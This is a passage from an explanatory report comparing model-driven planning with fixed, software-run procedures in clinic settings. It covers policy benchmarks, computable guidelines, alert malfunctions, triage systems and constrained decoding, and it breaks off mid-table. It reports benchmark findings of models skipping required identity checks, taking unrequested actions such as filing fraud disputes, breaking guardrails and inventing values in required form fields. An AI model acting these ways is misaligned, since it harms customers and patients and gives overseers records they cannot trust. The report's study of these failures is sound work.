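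The structured design was at least consistent. Teixeira ran 150 of the questions three times each, and for 98.67% of them the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Direct SQL was almost as consistent, at 98.00%. Only about a quarter of answers were correct overall, so most of that consistency must have come from questions that were answered wrong all three times.

#### Learned and reasoned choices

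Choosing one action from a short list is easier for a model. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, studied a 27-billion-parameter Korean model that had to pick one of seven actions under a written policy: answer, ask for missing information, ask for confirmation, use one tool, use several, escalate or refuse. They compared its immediate choices with those it made after reasoning, which here means writing out intermediate text first.

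Reasoning did not detectably improve accuracy on the kinds of policy the model had trained on. The immediate choice was correct in 94.14% of 2,800 cases and the reasoned choice in 93.46%. The immediate choice also changed less often after a server restart, in 0.29% of cases on average compared with 3.00% for the reasoned choice.

On unfamiliar policies, however, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.7% to 88.0% across 300 new cases. Using reasoning only when the model was unsure brought accuracy to 85.7%, with reasoning used on half the cases. This avoided less reasoning than it might have, because the model was often confident and wrong when it answered without reasoning.

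Extra training improved accuracy on the distinctions it covered, by 17.5 points on whether to answer or use a tool and by 20.0 points on whether to use a tool or ask for confirmation. The researchers detected no improvement on whether to refuse or escalate, a distinction they had left out of the training. A clinic that trains a model on its current policy should therefore expect to test it again, and perhaps retrain it, when the policy changes.

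Even with reasoning, the model chose wrongly in 12% of the unfamiliar cases. A small rule program determined the correct answers from facts such as whether required information was missing and whether an action needed the customer's consent. Once those facts are known, the program can choose the action without a model. The researchers kept a case only if two other models could each recover its facts from the text, so extracting the facts and applying the rules would have given the right action in these cases. Real messages aren't filtered this way, so we can't infer from these cases how often extraction would succeed at a clinic.

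### The case for letting the model plan

A procedure library covers only what its authors anticipated, and people change their requests partway through. *τ-knowledge*, a test from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, includes bank customers who reveal new circumstances mid-task, such as a medical emergency. The strongest agents search the bank's documents again and may find a procedure they had no reason to look for earlier. A fixed script would continue with the original request unless its author had included a way to exit.

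In some tasks, the method itself is unknown. Bray and colleagues consider runtime planning appropriate for open-ended research, method discovery and operational planning. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, a fixed program failed on some simulated science experiments, such as growing plants and working out how traits pass from parents to offspring, because they required discoveries that no fixed procedure could anticipate. A freely planning agent also failed on them.

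Imposing a fixed order can also make a capable model less accurate. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested four models on SOP-Bench, a collection of business tasks with written standard operating procedures. The model either received the whole procedure in its prompt or worked with a server that released each step only after the model had reported on the previous one. Step-by-step release reduced the three larger models' accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Averaged over all four models, the losses were largest in procedures with many branches, such as video classification (21.6 points). A model that sees only one step cannot look ahead or compensate for a mistake in the procedure.

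The same experiment shows why accuracy alone may not be enough. In one task, models had to check the identity and background of a business customer. When they were given the whole procedure, they reached 31–49% of their correct answers without making any of the required checks. When they were given one step at a time, that share fell to 0–8%. A bank that must prove it made those checks could not accept an answer reached without them, even if the customer turned out to be legitimate.

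Releasing steps one at a time did not guarantee that the model completed all of them. Schabert and Peters counted a run as following the procedure if it used at least half of the expected tools. By that measure, releasing steps one at a time raised adherence from 76–95% to 95–99%. By a stricter measure that required every expected tool, adherence fell for two of the larger models, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. A program that calls the checks itself would avoid this problem.

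Another weakness of SOP-Bench is that its scorer ignores the values that models pass to tools, according to *MENTOR* (2026). In a patient-registration task, agents often entered wrong details, which would be input errors in a real clinic, but the simulated tool returned the correct record anyway.

Some designs fall between a fixed procedure and full freedom. In *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026), a model wrote a complete plan at the start and software executed it, with at most one repair. This beat step-by-step planning in 16 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but step-by-step planning remained preferable when each result substantially changed what to do next. For the clinic, planning once would suit gathering records from several systems better than questioning a patient whose answers keep changing what to ask next.

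### How well current models follow written policy

If models followed written policy reliably, an organization could give them the policy and skip much of the programming. Several 2026 benchmarks test whether models do this, or something close to it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the older τ-bench, in which an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer and must obey rules, such as those on refunds. According to Sierra, leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of its airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try.

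Its banking successor in *τ-knowledge* is harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and a typical task draws on about 19 of them. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* gives later scores on these banking tasks. In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on changing records in a simulated game, a music service and a meeting planner. Their tasks measure careful tool use more than obedience to policy.

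AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, tests models on business workflows in simulated office software. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran 657 private tasks from it in July and measured the share of objectives that a model completed without breaking a guardrail, a rule about what it must not do. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* shows the current scores.

| Test | Leading model | Score per run | Passed on every run | Source |
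|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (four runs) | Sierra |
| Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (four runs) | Sierra |
| Banking, latest | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – | Artificial Analysis |
| Changing records, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 73.8% | Under 60% (three runs) | Zheng and colleagues |
| Business workflows, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 48.6% | – | Artificial Analysis |
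| Business workflows, latest | Gemini 4 Neon | 79.3% | – | Artificial Analysis |

The best banking score doubled within the year, and the workflow score rose by about 30 points after July. These gains are weakening any argument for fixed procedures that depends on models being bad at following rules.

Consistency is improving too, though it remains well below the single-run scores. If every banking task gave GPT-5.5 the same 37.4% chance and the runs were independent, it would pass all four runs on only about 2% of tasks:

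$$0.374^4 \approx 0.02$$

The actual figure was 20.6%, so the model must handle some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. Designers can use repeated testing to find which kinds of request it handles consistently, and need to consider only those for more freedom. Even so, GPT-5.5 would fail at least once in four tries on nearly half of the tasks it would pass on a single try.

A model can also finish the work while breaking the rules. On the business workflows, Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of objectives at its highest setting, but the figure fell to 79.3% when Artificial Analysis excluded work that involved a violation. Some small, older models recorded no violations, perhaps because they did so little. In banking, Sierra found that many models did what the customer wanted and then did something nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

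Other results are similar. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the best score is 68% for operations tasks but only 43.33% for human resources, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads. In *MANTRA* (2026), six models attempted 285 procedure-following tasks five times each, and none reached very high compliance. Weaker models tended to change a record before reading anything, which in the clinic could mean renewing the prescription before looking at the chart. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gave agents built on six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt at each of 75 healthcare tasks. Scores rose steadily from one model generation to the next but left a lot of room for improvement.

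These scores don't translate directly into error rates for a real service. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that audits of τ-bench have shown that small ambiguities in a policy can change whether a run counts as a success. None of these benchmarks tests a fixed procedure on the same tasks. A fixed design would avoid some of the failures, but it could still misinterpret the customer, and Teixeira's results show how often that can happen.

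The benchmark gains matter most where no approved method exists or its inputs don't fit into structured fields. As models improve, an organization can reasonably let them plan more of that work, starting with reversible steps. The gains matter little for the anemia protocol, because a short program can follow it perfectly. Dangerous actions still need firm limits, since a model that breaks a rule once in a thousand requests will break it regularly in a busy service.

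Such limits can work however the model operates. *Blueprint First, Model Second* describes a diagnostic step that briefly freezes a server, disrupting its users. Engineers added a check that blocks the step until the server has stopped handling users' requests. Roughly six incidents a quarter had involved running the step on a server still in use, and after the check was added there were none. The same check would stop a planning agent, provided the agent could not bypass it.

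## Writing procedures that software can run

People write clinical guidelines for readers who can fill in what the text leaves out. A nurse who reads "review patients with low blood pressure before renewing" knows roughly what counts as low and what a review involves. Software needs an exact threshold and a defined set of steps, and two hospitals may define them differently. *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts* attributes incomplete and divergent electronic versions of guidelines to such assumptions, gaps and ambiguities.

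Authors therefore usually work in stages. *Solving pain points in guideline development and implementation using human‐centered design* lists four: the published text, a semi-structured form such as a flow diagram or decision tree, a structured specification with standard codes, and software running in a particular hospital. The second stage is especially useful for review because experts who can't read code can still check a table. For *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool*, which covers heart risk in children, the developers drew up a matrix matching risk factors to the recommendations they trigger. The chair of the panel that wrote the guideline reviewed the conversion.

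Chehab, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Development of computable guidelines*, want guideline authors to do more of the work of making guidelines computable. In their checklist, they ask authors to state each recommendation as observable conditions and actions, define every data element, and include informatics specialists from the start. They expect this to cost more at first but save money later, because hospitals would no longer have to interpret the same guideline separately. They haven't measured either effect.

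### A renewal procedure in four rules

Suppose the clinic wants a procedure for renewing lisinopril. The drug can affect the kidneys, so patients need regular blood tests. The team turns the clinic's written policy into conditions and actions (the thresholds here are invented):

1. If systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) is below 100, hold the renewal and have a nurse call today.
2. If the patient feels dizzy on standing, do the same.
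3. If systolic pressure is above 100, the patient isn't dizzy and has had a kidney blood test in the past year, renew for three months.
4. If three or fewer tablets are left, send a week's supply so that the patient doesn't run out.

The team also lists the inputs:

| Input | Unit or values | Permitted range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | mmHg | 50–300, measured in the past 12 months | Chart |
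| Dizziness on standing | Yes, no, not stated | – | Model |
| Last kidney blood test | Normal or abnormal, with a date | No future dates | Laboratory record |
| Tablets left | Single tablets, not boxes | 0–200 | Model |

The software treats a value outside its range as missing. That catches a pressure of 1,280 typed for 128, but not 182 typed for 128.

The four rules have several faults, although they look complete. A pressure of exactly 100 satisfies neither rule 1 nor rule 3. This will come up often, because people who measure blood pressure by hand tend to round.

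Rules 2 and 4 conflict for the patient who wrote in about dizziness and had two tablets left. Sending a week's supply could keep that patient on a dose that is too strong, while holding the renewal could leave them with nothing in two days. The clinical lead, rather than a programmer, should settle this, and decides that the hold takes priority because the nurse will call before the tablets run out and can arrange more. Rules 3 and 4 also overlap, so a stable patient with two tablets left would receive both three months' supply and an extra week's.

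Rule 3 requires only that the patient has had a blood test. A nurse would look at the result, but software that follows the rule literally would renew the tablets of someone whose test last week showed failing kidneys.

Many patients will write "more lisinopril please" without mentioning dizziness. If the programmer codes "isn't dizzy" as "the field does not contain *yes*", an empty field passes and the renewal goes through, so the rule has to require an actual "no".

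The corrected table looks like this:

| Rule | Systolic pressure | Dizzy on standing | Last kidney test | Tablets left | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 100 | Any | Any | Any | Hold; nurse calls today |
| 2 | Any | Yes | Any | Any | Hold; nurse calls today |
| 3 | 100 or over | No | Normal, within 12 months | Any | Renew for 3 months |
| 4 | 100 or over | No | Normal, over 12 months ago | 3 or fewer | Send 7 tablets; book a test |
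| – | Anything else | | | | Staff member decides today |

"Any" includes a missing value. Rules 1 and 2 can both match, but they lead to the same action, and no other rules overlap, so the order of the rules doesn't matter.

Each of the four inputs falls into one of three groups. Pressure, for example, is under 100, 100 or over, or missing. That makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. Rules 1 and 2 cover 45 of them, rule 3 covers three and rule 4 covers one. The other 32 go to staff. Most real requests would probably fall under rule 3, so the number of combinations doesn't indicate how much work staff will get.

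Published guidelines have gaps of this kind too. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies of automated methods for producing guidelines. In one, a logic check found that hypertension guidance explicitly covered only 12.6% of theoretical patient profiles, although it covered 55% of patients. Other checks found contradictory recommendations, dead ends and overlapping medication schedules that human reviewers often miss.

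#### Tests, approval and version

The team writes down the expected result for a set of cases before running them. Each fault found so far becomes a test:

| Reason for the test | Systolic | Dizzy | Kidney test | Tablets | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal | 128 | No | Normal, 4 months ago | 10 | Renew |
| Boundary | 100 | No | Normal, 4 months ago | 10 | Renew |
| Just below the boundary | 99 | No | Normal, 4 months ago | 10 | Nurse |
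| Missing value | 128 | Not stated | Normal, 4 months ago | 10 | Staff |
| Conflicting rules | 118 | Yes | Normal, 4 months ago | 2 | Nurse |
| Bad test result | 128 | No | Abnormal, 1 week ago | 10 | Staff |

Tests like these find faults. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a system that warns about interactions between drugs and laboratory tests. In its first trial on fictitious and real patients, it detected 76% of the interactions. The developers then fixed bugs and retested until no problems remained, and the system detected all of the interactions. Because they had tuned it to these cases, only a test on new patients could show how well it worked on others.

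The clinical lead and a pharmacist then approve the table, the tests and the code, and the team gives the procedure a version number. Chehab and colleagues recommend labels that distinguish minor updates from those that affect decisions. For example, changing the threshold from 100 to 105 might turn version 1.0 into 2.0, while correcting a spelling mistake would turn version 1.0 into 1.0.1. They also recommend linking each version of the software's rules to the version of the guideline it implements. When the guideline changes, the clinic can find every procedure that depends on it.

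#### Standard formats

The clinic could store these rules in one of several standard formats:

- **Arden Syntax** packages each medical rule as a separate module with its trigger, data, logic and action. It doesn't standardize the underlying data structures and codes, so hospitals have to adapt each module to their own records.
- **Clinical Quality Language** expresses conditions on coded patient data, such as "the latest systolic pressure from the past 12 months is under 100". Hospitals can use the same logic for decision support and for measuring quality of care.
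- **FHIR PlanDefinition** is part of FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. It sets out which actions follow from which conditions and in what order, and it often relies on Clinical Quality Language for the conditions.
- **Decision Model and Notation (DMN)** is a standard for business rules. It uses decision tables like the one above, with a setting for what happens when several rows match.

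In *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures* (2026), Porcelli recommends combining DMN with language models so that business leaders can own the decision logic while engineers look after the architecture. A standard format makes rules easier to share and inspect, but any of these formats could hold the faulty lisinopril rules as well as the corrected ones.

### Models as drafters

Writing rules takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tested whether models can produce a first draft. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Claude Opus 4.5 worked from British guidelines on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer. It listed the medical terms in the text, defined relations between them, and then combined the terms and relations into rules. Each step used six worked examples from the pancreatic guidelines and produced an output that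 people could inspect and correct. The model produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer, and three clinicians compared each rule with the original text.

The clinicians judged most of the translations correct. The most common error was leaving something out of a rule that otherwise looked right, such as the word "urgent" or the disease for which a patient needed surveillance. The model consistently mishandled the advice to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, because it didn't represent the drainage as a separate step. It rarely invented content. The only instance in the pancreatic rules was changing a plain CT scan to a "pancreatic protocol CT", a term that appeared often in the nearby text.

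The researchers then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases. On average, 89% of the system's recommendations matched the clinicians' reading of the guideline, and it made 77% of the recommendations it should have made. Most errors arose when the model extracted facts from the cases, so they reflect interpretation more than the drafted rules. The cases triggered only about 64% of the rules, which left the rest untested. The reasoning engine also treated any fact missing from a case as false, the same problem as with the empty dizziness field.

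In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the harder task of writing rules for triaging COVID-19 patients without a guideline to translate. The benchmark was a set of 41 rules that senior clinicians had written and two hospitals had used. The researchers ran each draft on 3,277 sets of readings from 109 patients and counted how often it gave the same result (red, amber, green or uncertain) as the clinicians' rules.

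When the prompt didn't say which patient data were available, some drafts dealt with curfews and mask wearing instead of triage. When the prompt listed the data fields, average agreement with the clinicians' rules over ten attempts ranged from 32% to 71% for the ordinary models, depending on the model and prompt, and from 36% to 82% for the reasoning models. Individual attempts varied far more. With one prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's drafts agreed with the rules on between 2% and 85% of the readings.

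Seven of the eight models typically wrote only 4 to 9 rules. In some drafts, a later rule replaced a correct amber result with red. Others never returned "uncertain" when data were missing.

Agreement with one hospital's rules does not guarantee safety. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably make fewer logical errors, but they would still lack any local thresholds they weren't given, as with the anemia protocol. Together, the two studies support using models to translate expert-approved text rather than to invent the rules.

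A second model can help reviewers decide which outputs to check. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro sort 385 recommendations on genes and medicines into categories such as "change medication". Each model classified every recommendation 20 times, and the researchers compared the two models' most frequent answers. These answers differed for 44 recommendations, which went to manual review. Pharmacists found one error among the 341 recommendations for which the answers matched. Model fees totaled $0.76.

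Drafted rules are harder to compare than categories because the same logic can be written in many ways. But the clinic could run two drafts of the lisinopril procedure on all 81 combinations and send reviewers any combination for which the drafts produce different actions.

#### Why drafting carries a different risk

When a model drafts a rule from a guideline, reviewers can compare the two, run the rule on test cases and reject it if they find mistakes, all before anyone relies on it. A model that makes decisions during use may make a new mistake with any message, and the patient may be affected before anyone notices.

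However, if a drafted rule lacks the word "urgent" and nobody notices, the software may delay every patient who fits the rule. A model deciding case by case might have treated most of them as urgent. The clinic therefore relies heavily on its reviewers, and reviewers don't always agree. In the cancer study, reviewers' agreement on the drafted rules was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

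Omissions are probably the hardest errors for reviewers to catch, because nothing in the rule looks wrong. Reviewers will probably catch more of them if they go through the guideline and check that each condition, qualifier and time limit appears in the rule, instead of reading the rule and asking whether it seems sensible.

### How approved rules stop working

An approved rule depends on codes and data that other people can change. Amiodarone, a medicine for irregular heartbeat, can disturb the thyroid, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and hadn't been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

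Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, explain why this went unnoticed for more than three years. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the alert wouldn't have fired for them in the first year even if it had been working. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the system to outsiders when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed it the next day. The researchers estimated that the system had missed 9,774 of 33,293 expected alerts, though one patient could account for several.

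The discovery led the team to plot how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts fired. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017), Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues did the same for 226 rules at an Oregon hospital. The table combines some of their cases with two from *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*.

| Rule | What went wrong | Effect | How people found it | Source |
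|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two unfinished conditions, apparently by accident | About 177,000 missed alerts in 850 days | Plot of alerts over time | Wright and colleagues |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | After a restart, a drug classification service listed no drugs in the class | About 70,000 extra alerts in 19 days | Users complained | Wright and colleagues |
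| Order form for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | A new drug list contained the real drug record instead of the placeholder the rule looked for | Fell from at least 60 alerts a month to under 10 | Plot | Kassakian and colleagues |
| Flu vaccine before discharge | Staff forgot to switch the rule back on for the season | Missing in two winters | Plot | Kassakian and colleagues |
| Height record for cancer patients | The record system no longer used the clinic's department entry | No alerts | Plot | Kassakian and colleagues |
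| Help to stop smoking | A new nasal spray shared an ingredient with a smoking treatment | Missed alerts | A researcher saw a Facebook ad for the spray | *Medication routes* |
| Blood levels of cyclosporine | The rule counted eye drops as well as capsules | Needless alerts | Users' comments, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" | *Medication routes* |

Users complain about needless alerts because they have to dismiss them, but they rarely report an alert that fails to appear, since they may not know to expect it. Before the study, neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions confirmed in Oregon. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, 27 of whom had experienced at least one malfunction. User reports were one way that 24 of the officers had discovered malfunctions, while only six mentioned reviewing performance reports. The survey wasn't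 representative, but it suggests that many hospitals were relying on a method that tends to miss silent failures.

Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a site with more than 200 alerts can expect one or two malfunctions a year. The true rate may be higher, because they couldn't explain nine other odd patterns. They also tried flagging rules automatically when the number of alerts crossed statistical limits. This flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious rules to which the method applied, but also 44 rules that had looked normal to the expert, all of which someone would have to investigate.

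Other hospitals have had similar trouble with codes. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of the US Veterans Affairs health system, describes inactivated radiology codes that failed to trigger notifications. It also describes a laboratory test with no cutoff for "abnormal" on file, so the system didn't flag an abnormal result and the clinician missed it. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns across organizations and record systems, including code changes, software upgrades and problems moving rules from one computing environment to another.

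A rule can also go out of date even when its code and data haven't changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at the Mayo Clinic, where staff began overriding an alert about infection precautions much more often in April 2023. The researchers spotted the rise on a graph, but technical staff found no logical error or recent change in the alert. Interviews then revealed several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

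Version numbers help with such investigations only if every change to a live rule creates a new version. In the lead test case, the manual change log had no entry for the faulty edit and the automatic log was defective, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained. Wright and colleagues recommend retesting every rule, including unchanged ones, after any rule change or major software upgrade. They also recommend that someone other than the author test each rule, and that the people who maintain codes warn the people who maintain rules.

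The lisinopril procedure could fail in similar ways. If the laboratory gave the kidney test a new code, results under the old code would remain valid for up to a year. As those results expired, more and more patients would appear overdue, and the clinic would book tests they had already had. Patients would probably complain, so staff would find out eventually. But if the feed of new blood pressure readings stopped, the procedure would keep using each patient's last reading until it was 12 months old. Someone whose pressure had since dropped to 90 could still get a three-month renewal, and the result would look normal. A daily count of new readings would reveal the problem much sooner.

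## Turning free text into a procedure and its inputs

A well-tested procedure helps a patient only if the patient's message is matched to it. Emergency call handlers do this matching by listening to callers, and they often pick the wrong protocol. Two research teams have given the job to language models and measured how often the steps go wrong. Both systems do triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it.

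*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around 314 commercial guidelines that nurses use for telephone triage. The system starts from the note a nurse writes during the call. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents TriageMD, which chats with the patient directly and follows 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide.

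### From a note to a level of care

One of the ALLMTS test notes describes a 59-year-old woman whose left arm suddenly went weak half an hour ago. She dropped a pan and couldn't move her fingers, but within five minutes the weakness had gone. Brief weakness on one side can be a warning of a stroke, even if it passes. The system handles the note in five steps:

1. The model extracts the stated facts. It records age and sex only if the note gives them and otherwise leaves the field empty. It also records the main reason for the visit, here brief arm weakness.
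2. Software narrows the library. It removes guidelines meant for other kinds of patient, and a search keeps the 50 closest matches.
3. The model reads a short description of each candidate and picks one title, or "none" if nothing is relevant.
4. The model answers "true" or "false" to every question in that guideline.
5. Software applies a fixed rule. It starts at the most urgent level of care and stops at the first question with the answer "true".

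The search in step 2 compares meanings, so the note and the title don't need to share any words. A separate model turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The software then scores each guideline by how closely its list points in the same direction as the note's:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

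A score of 1 means exactly the same direction.

The guidelines are proprietary, so the questions below are invented, but the result matches the reference answer for this patient.

| Level of care | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance now | Is one side of the body weak at this moment? | False |
| Emergency department now | Was one side weak earlier, even if the weakness has gone? | True |
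| See a doctor within 24 hours | Has an arm tingled for more than a day? | False |
| Care at home | Did the arm go numb only after the patient slept on it? | False |

The software stops at the second row and sends her to the emergency department. The model never chooses a level of care. If someone later asks why she went to hospital, staff can point to the guideline, the question and the answer.

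Some real questions have several parts. One asks whether the patient is vomiting and whether the vomit contains blood or black material, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. The software splits such questions into parts and combines the answers with ordinary logic. Some questions also link to a more suitable guideline. If the answer to one of these is "true", the system switches to that guideline and starts again, up to five times. Step 5 can therefore sometimes correct a wrong choice of guideline in step 3.

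The fixed rule makes some wrong answers more costly than others. A wrong "true" near the top overrides every correct answer below it and makes the case look too urgent. After a wrong "false", the software keeps going and may still find another reason for the same level. Suppose that 20 questions stand above the correct level and that the model wrongly answers "true" to each with a probability of 0.5%, independently. The chance of at least one such error is

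$$1-0.995^{20}\approx 0.095$$

so nearly one patient in ten would end up at too urgent a level. Longer guidelines therefore need a model that very rarely sees a symptom that isn't there.

### What a fixed form guarantees

In steps 3 and 4 the model has to fill in a form that follows a *schema*, a description of the fields and the values each one may hold. Many systems enforce the schema while the model is writing, a technique known as constrained decoding. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains the general method. Before the model adds its next piece of text, software checks every candidate piece against the schema and sets the probability of any that would break it to zero. The model then draws from the rest. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the formula:

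$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v\in V]}{\sum_{u\in V}p(u)}$$

Here *p(v)* is the model's original probability for the piece *v*, and *V* is the set of pieces the schema allows at that point. The term $\mathbf{1}[v\in V]$ is 1 for allowed pieces and 0 for others. Dividing by the sum makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the clinic gets the question about fasting, and the procedure field allows only "renewal" or "symptom". With invented figures, and treating each word as one piece, the formula gives:

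| Next word | Original probability | Allowed? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.92 | No | 0 |
| renewal | 0.06 | Yes | 0.75 |
| symptom | 0.02 | Yes | 0.25 |

Without the schema, the model would almost certainly have written "neither". The schema makes it choose a listed procedure, and it picks the renewal procedure three times out of four. Adding "none" to the list would have let it indicate that neither procedure fit.

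#### Valid forms with wrong values

Constrained decoding corrects the form of a model's output. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models and found that it raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from 79–93% to 100% for all five. It corrected errors such as a number written as text, but not mistakes in meaning.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) also checked the values in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. On questions about written text, GPT-5.4 produced a valid form 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values exactly matched the correct ones. The best of the 21 models reached 83.0%. In one case, a model recorded a product's target age as "25 to 35" when people at a meeting had said 15 to 35, an error that no schema check would catch. When the researchers turned on enforcement for three models, the accuracy of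 the values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

Exact matching is a harsh test because it marks "United States" wrong where the answer key has "American". One of the models compared also seems to come from the researchers' own company. Even so, the gap between valid forms and correct values appeared in every model.

The best score on meeting transcripts was only 23.7%, even though the transcripts were accurate. A triage system should score higher, because a nurse's note is easier to read than a long meeting with several speakers. But if the system worked from a recording of the call, speech recognition would add more errors.

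Field names also influence the values the model writes, because each name comes before its value in the output, as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* points out. If the clinic renamed `near_fall` to `fall_risk`, the model might start entering "yes" for frail patients who hadn't fallen. The team should rerun the tests after renaming a field, as it would after any other change.

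#### Forms that demand an answer

A required field can lead a model to invent a value. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 never made up the customer's mood when it answered in prose, but when a form required one, it invented a mood, such as "frustrated", for all 20 tickets.

Usman ran a larger version with social media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text. The models had to describe how people had reacted.

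| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | In a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" | In a form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman explicitly told six models not to guess, but the instruction made no difference to how four of them filled in the required form. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form at all. That is honest, but the software that needs the form would record a failure.

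The clinic already allows "not stated" for dizziness. It should allow it in every other field the model fills, then test whether its model uses the option, because this change solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but did very little for the open models.

### How errors add up along a path

TriageMD shows how much each step contributes to the total error. For the selection test, four models each wrote 20 opening statements per flowchart for imaginary patients, such as "I've been having a stomachache for a few hours now". The search proposed ten flowcharts, and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, picked one.

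| Method | Correct flowchart |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 78.40% |
| Search alone, first result | 82.14% |
| Search, then model | 84.66% |
| Search alone, somewhere in the first three | 95.29% |
| Search alone, somewhere in the first five | 97.71% |

The correct flowchart was among the first five results 97.71% of the time, so it was among the model's ten candidates at least that often. At least 13 of the 15 percentage points of error therefore came from the model's choice and not from the search. A current model would probably choose better, but some of the statements are hard for anyone to sort:

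- A 12-year-old girl reported an uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her anxious. The system picked "Anxiety" instead of "Chest Pain".
- A woman felt as if bugs were crawling on her skin. The system picked "Numbness or Tingling" instead of "Hallucinations".
- A five-year-old boy had a painful shoulder. The system picked "Limping in Children".
- A 17-year-old described painful, heavy periods. The system picked "Heavy Periods" instead of "Painful Periods", which may not have mattered much.

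Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients the three best search results alongside the system's own pick. That would probably help the boy's parents, but the girl might well choose "Anxiety" herself, because patients don't always know which symptom is dangerous.

Once TriageMD has a flowchart, it asks the patient one yes-or-no question at a time. The model classifies each reply by whether it is on topic, answers the question, means yes or no, and sounds unsure. The system moves on only after a clear yes or no, and otherwise asks again.

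By this measure, 99.10% of the system's responses were acceptable. Holding position counted as acceptable even if the model had misread the reply, because the system hadn't yet acted on the mistake. For vague replies like "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible", 99.69% of responses were acceptable, but the system moved on correctly in only 23.49% of cases and held position in nearly all the others. Holding position is sensible in these cases, but it makes the conversation longer.

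If a flowchart takes six questions, the chance of getting through without an error is about

$$0.8466\times 0.991^{6}\approx 0.80$$

Choosing the flowchart accounts for about 15 of the 20 lost percentage points, and the six questions together account for fewer than 5. Very short replies such as "Nope" were riskier and led to a wrong step 1.89% of the time. If a patient answered every question that way, the result would fall to about 0.76.

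This calculation assumes that errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a patient who describes the problem confusingly at the start is likely to give confusing answers later. If errors cluster in the same conversations, more conversations will have none, and the true figure would be above 0.80.

The share of patients who would get the right advice could be higher or lower than 0.80. The wrong flowchart can still end in the right advice, such as "see your doctor today", and a misread answer may not change the outcome. But a conversation that keeps holding position counts as error-free and may never reach any advice. Liu and colleagues tested replies one at a time and used no real patients, so the calculation is only an estimate of how whole conversations would go.

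### Following a guideline or just reading it

Janiszewski and colleagues compared ALLMTS with simpler ways of using the same model, GPT-5.2, on 566 written scenarios.

| Method | Correct level of care | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
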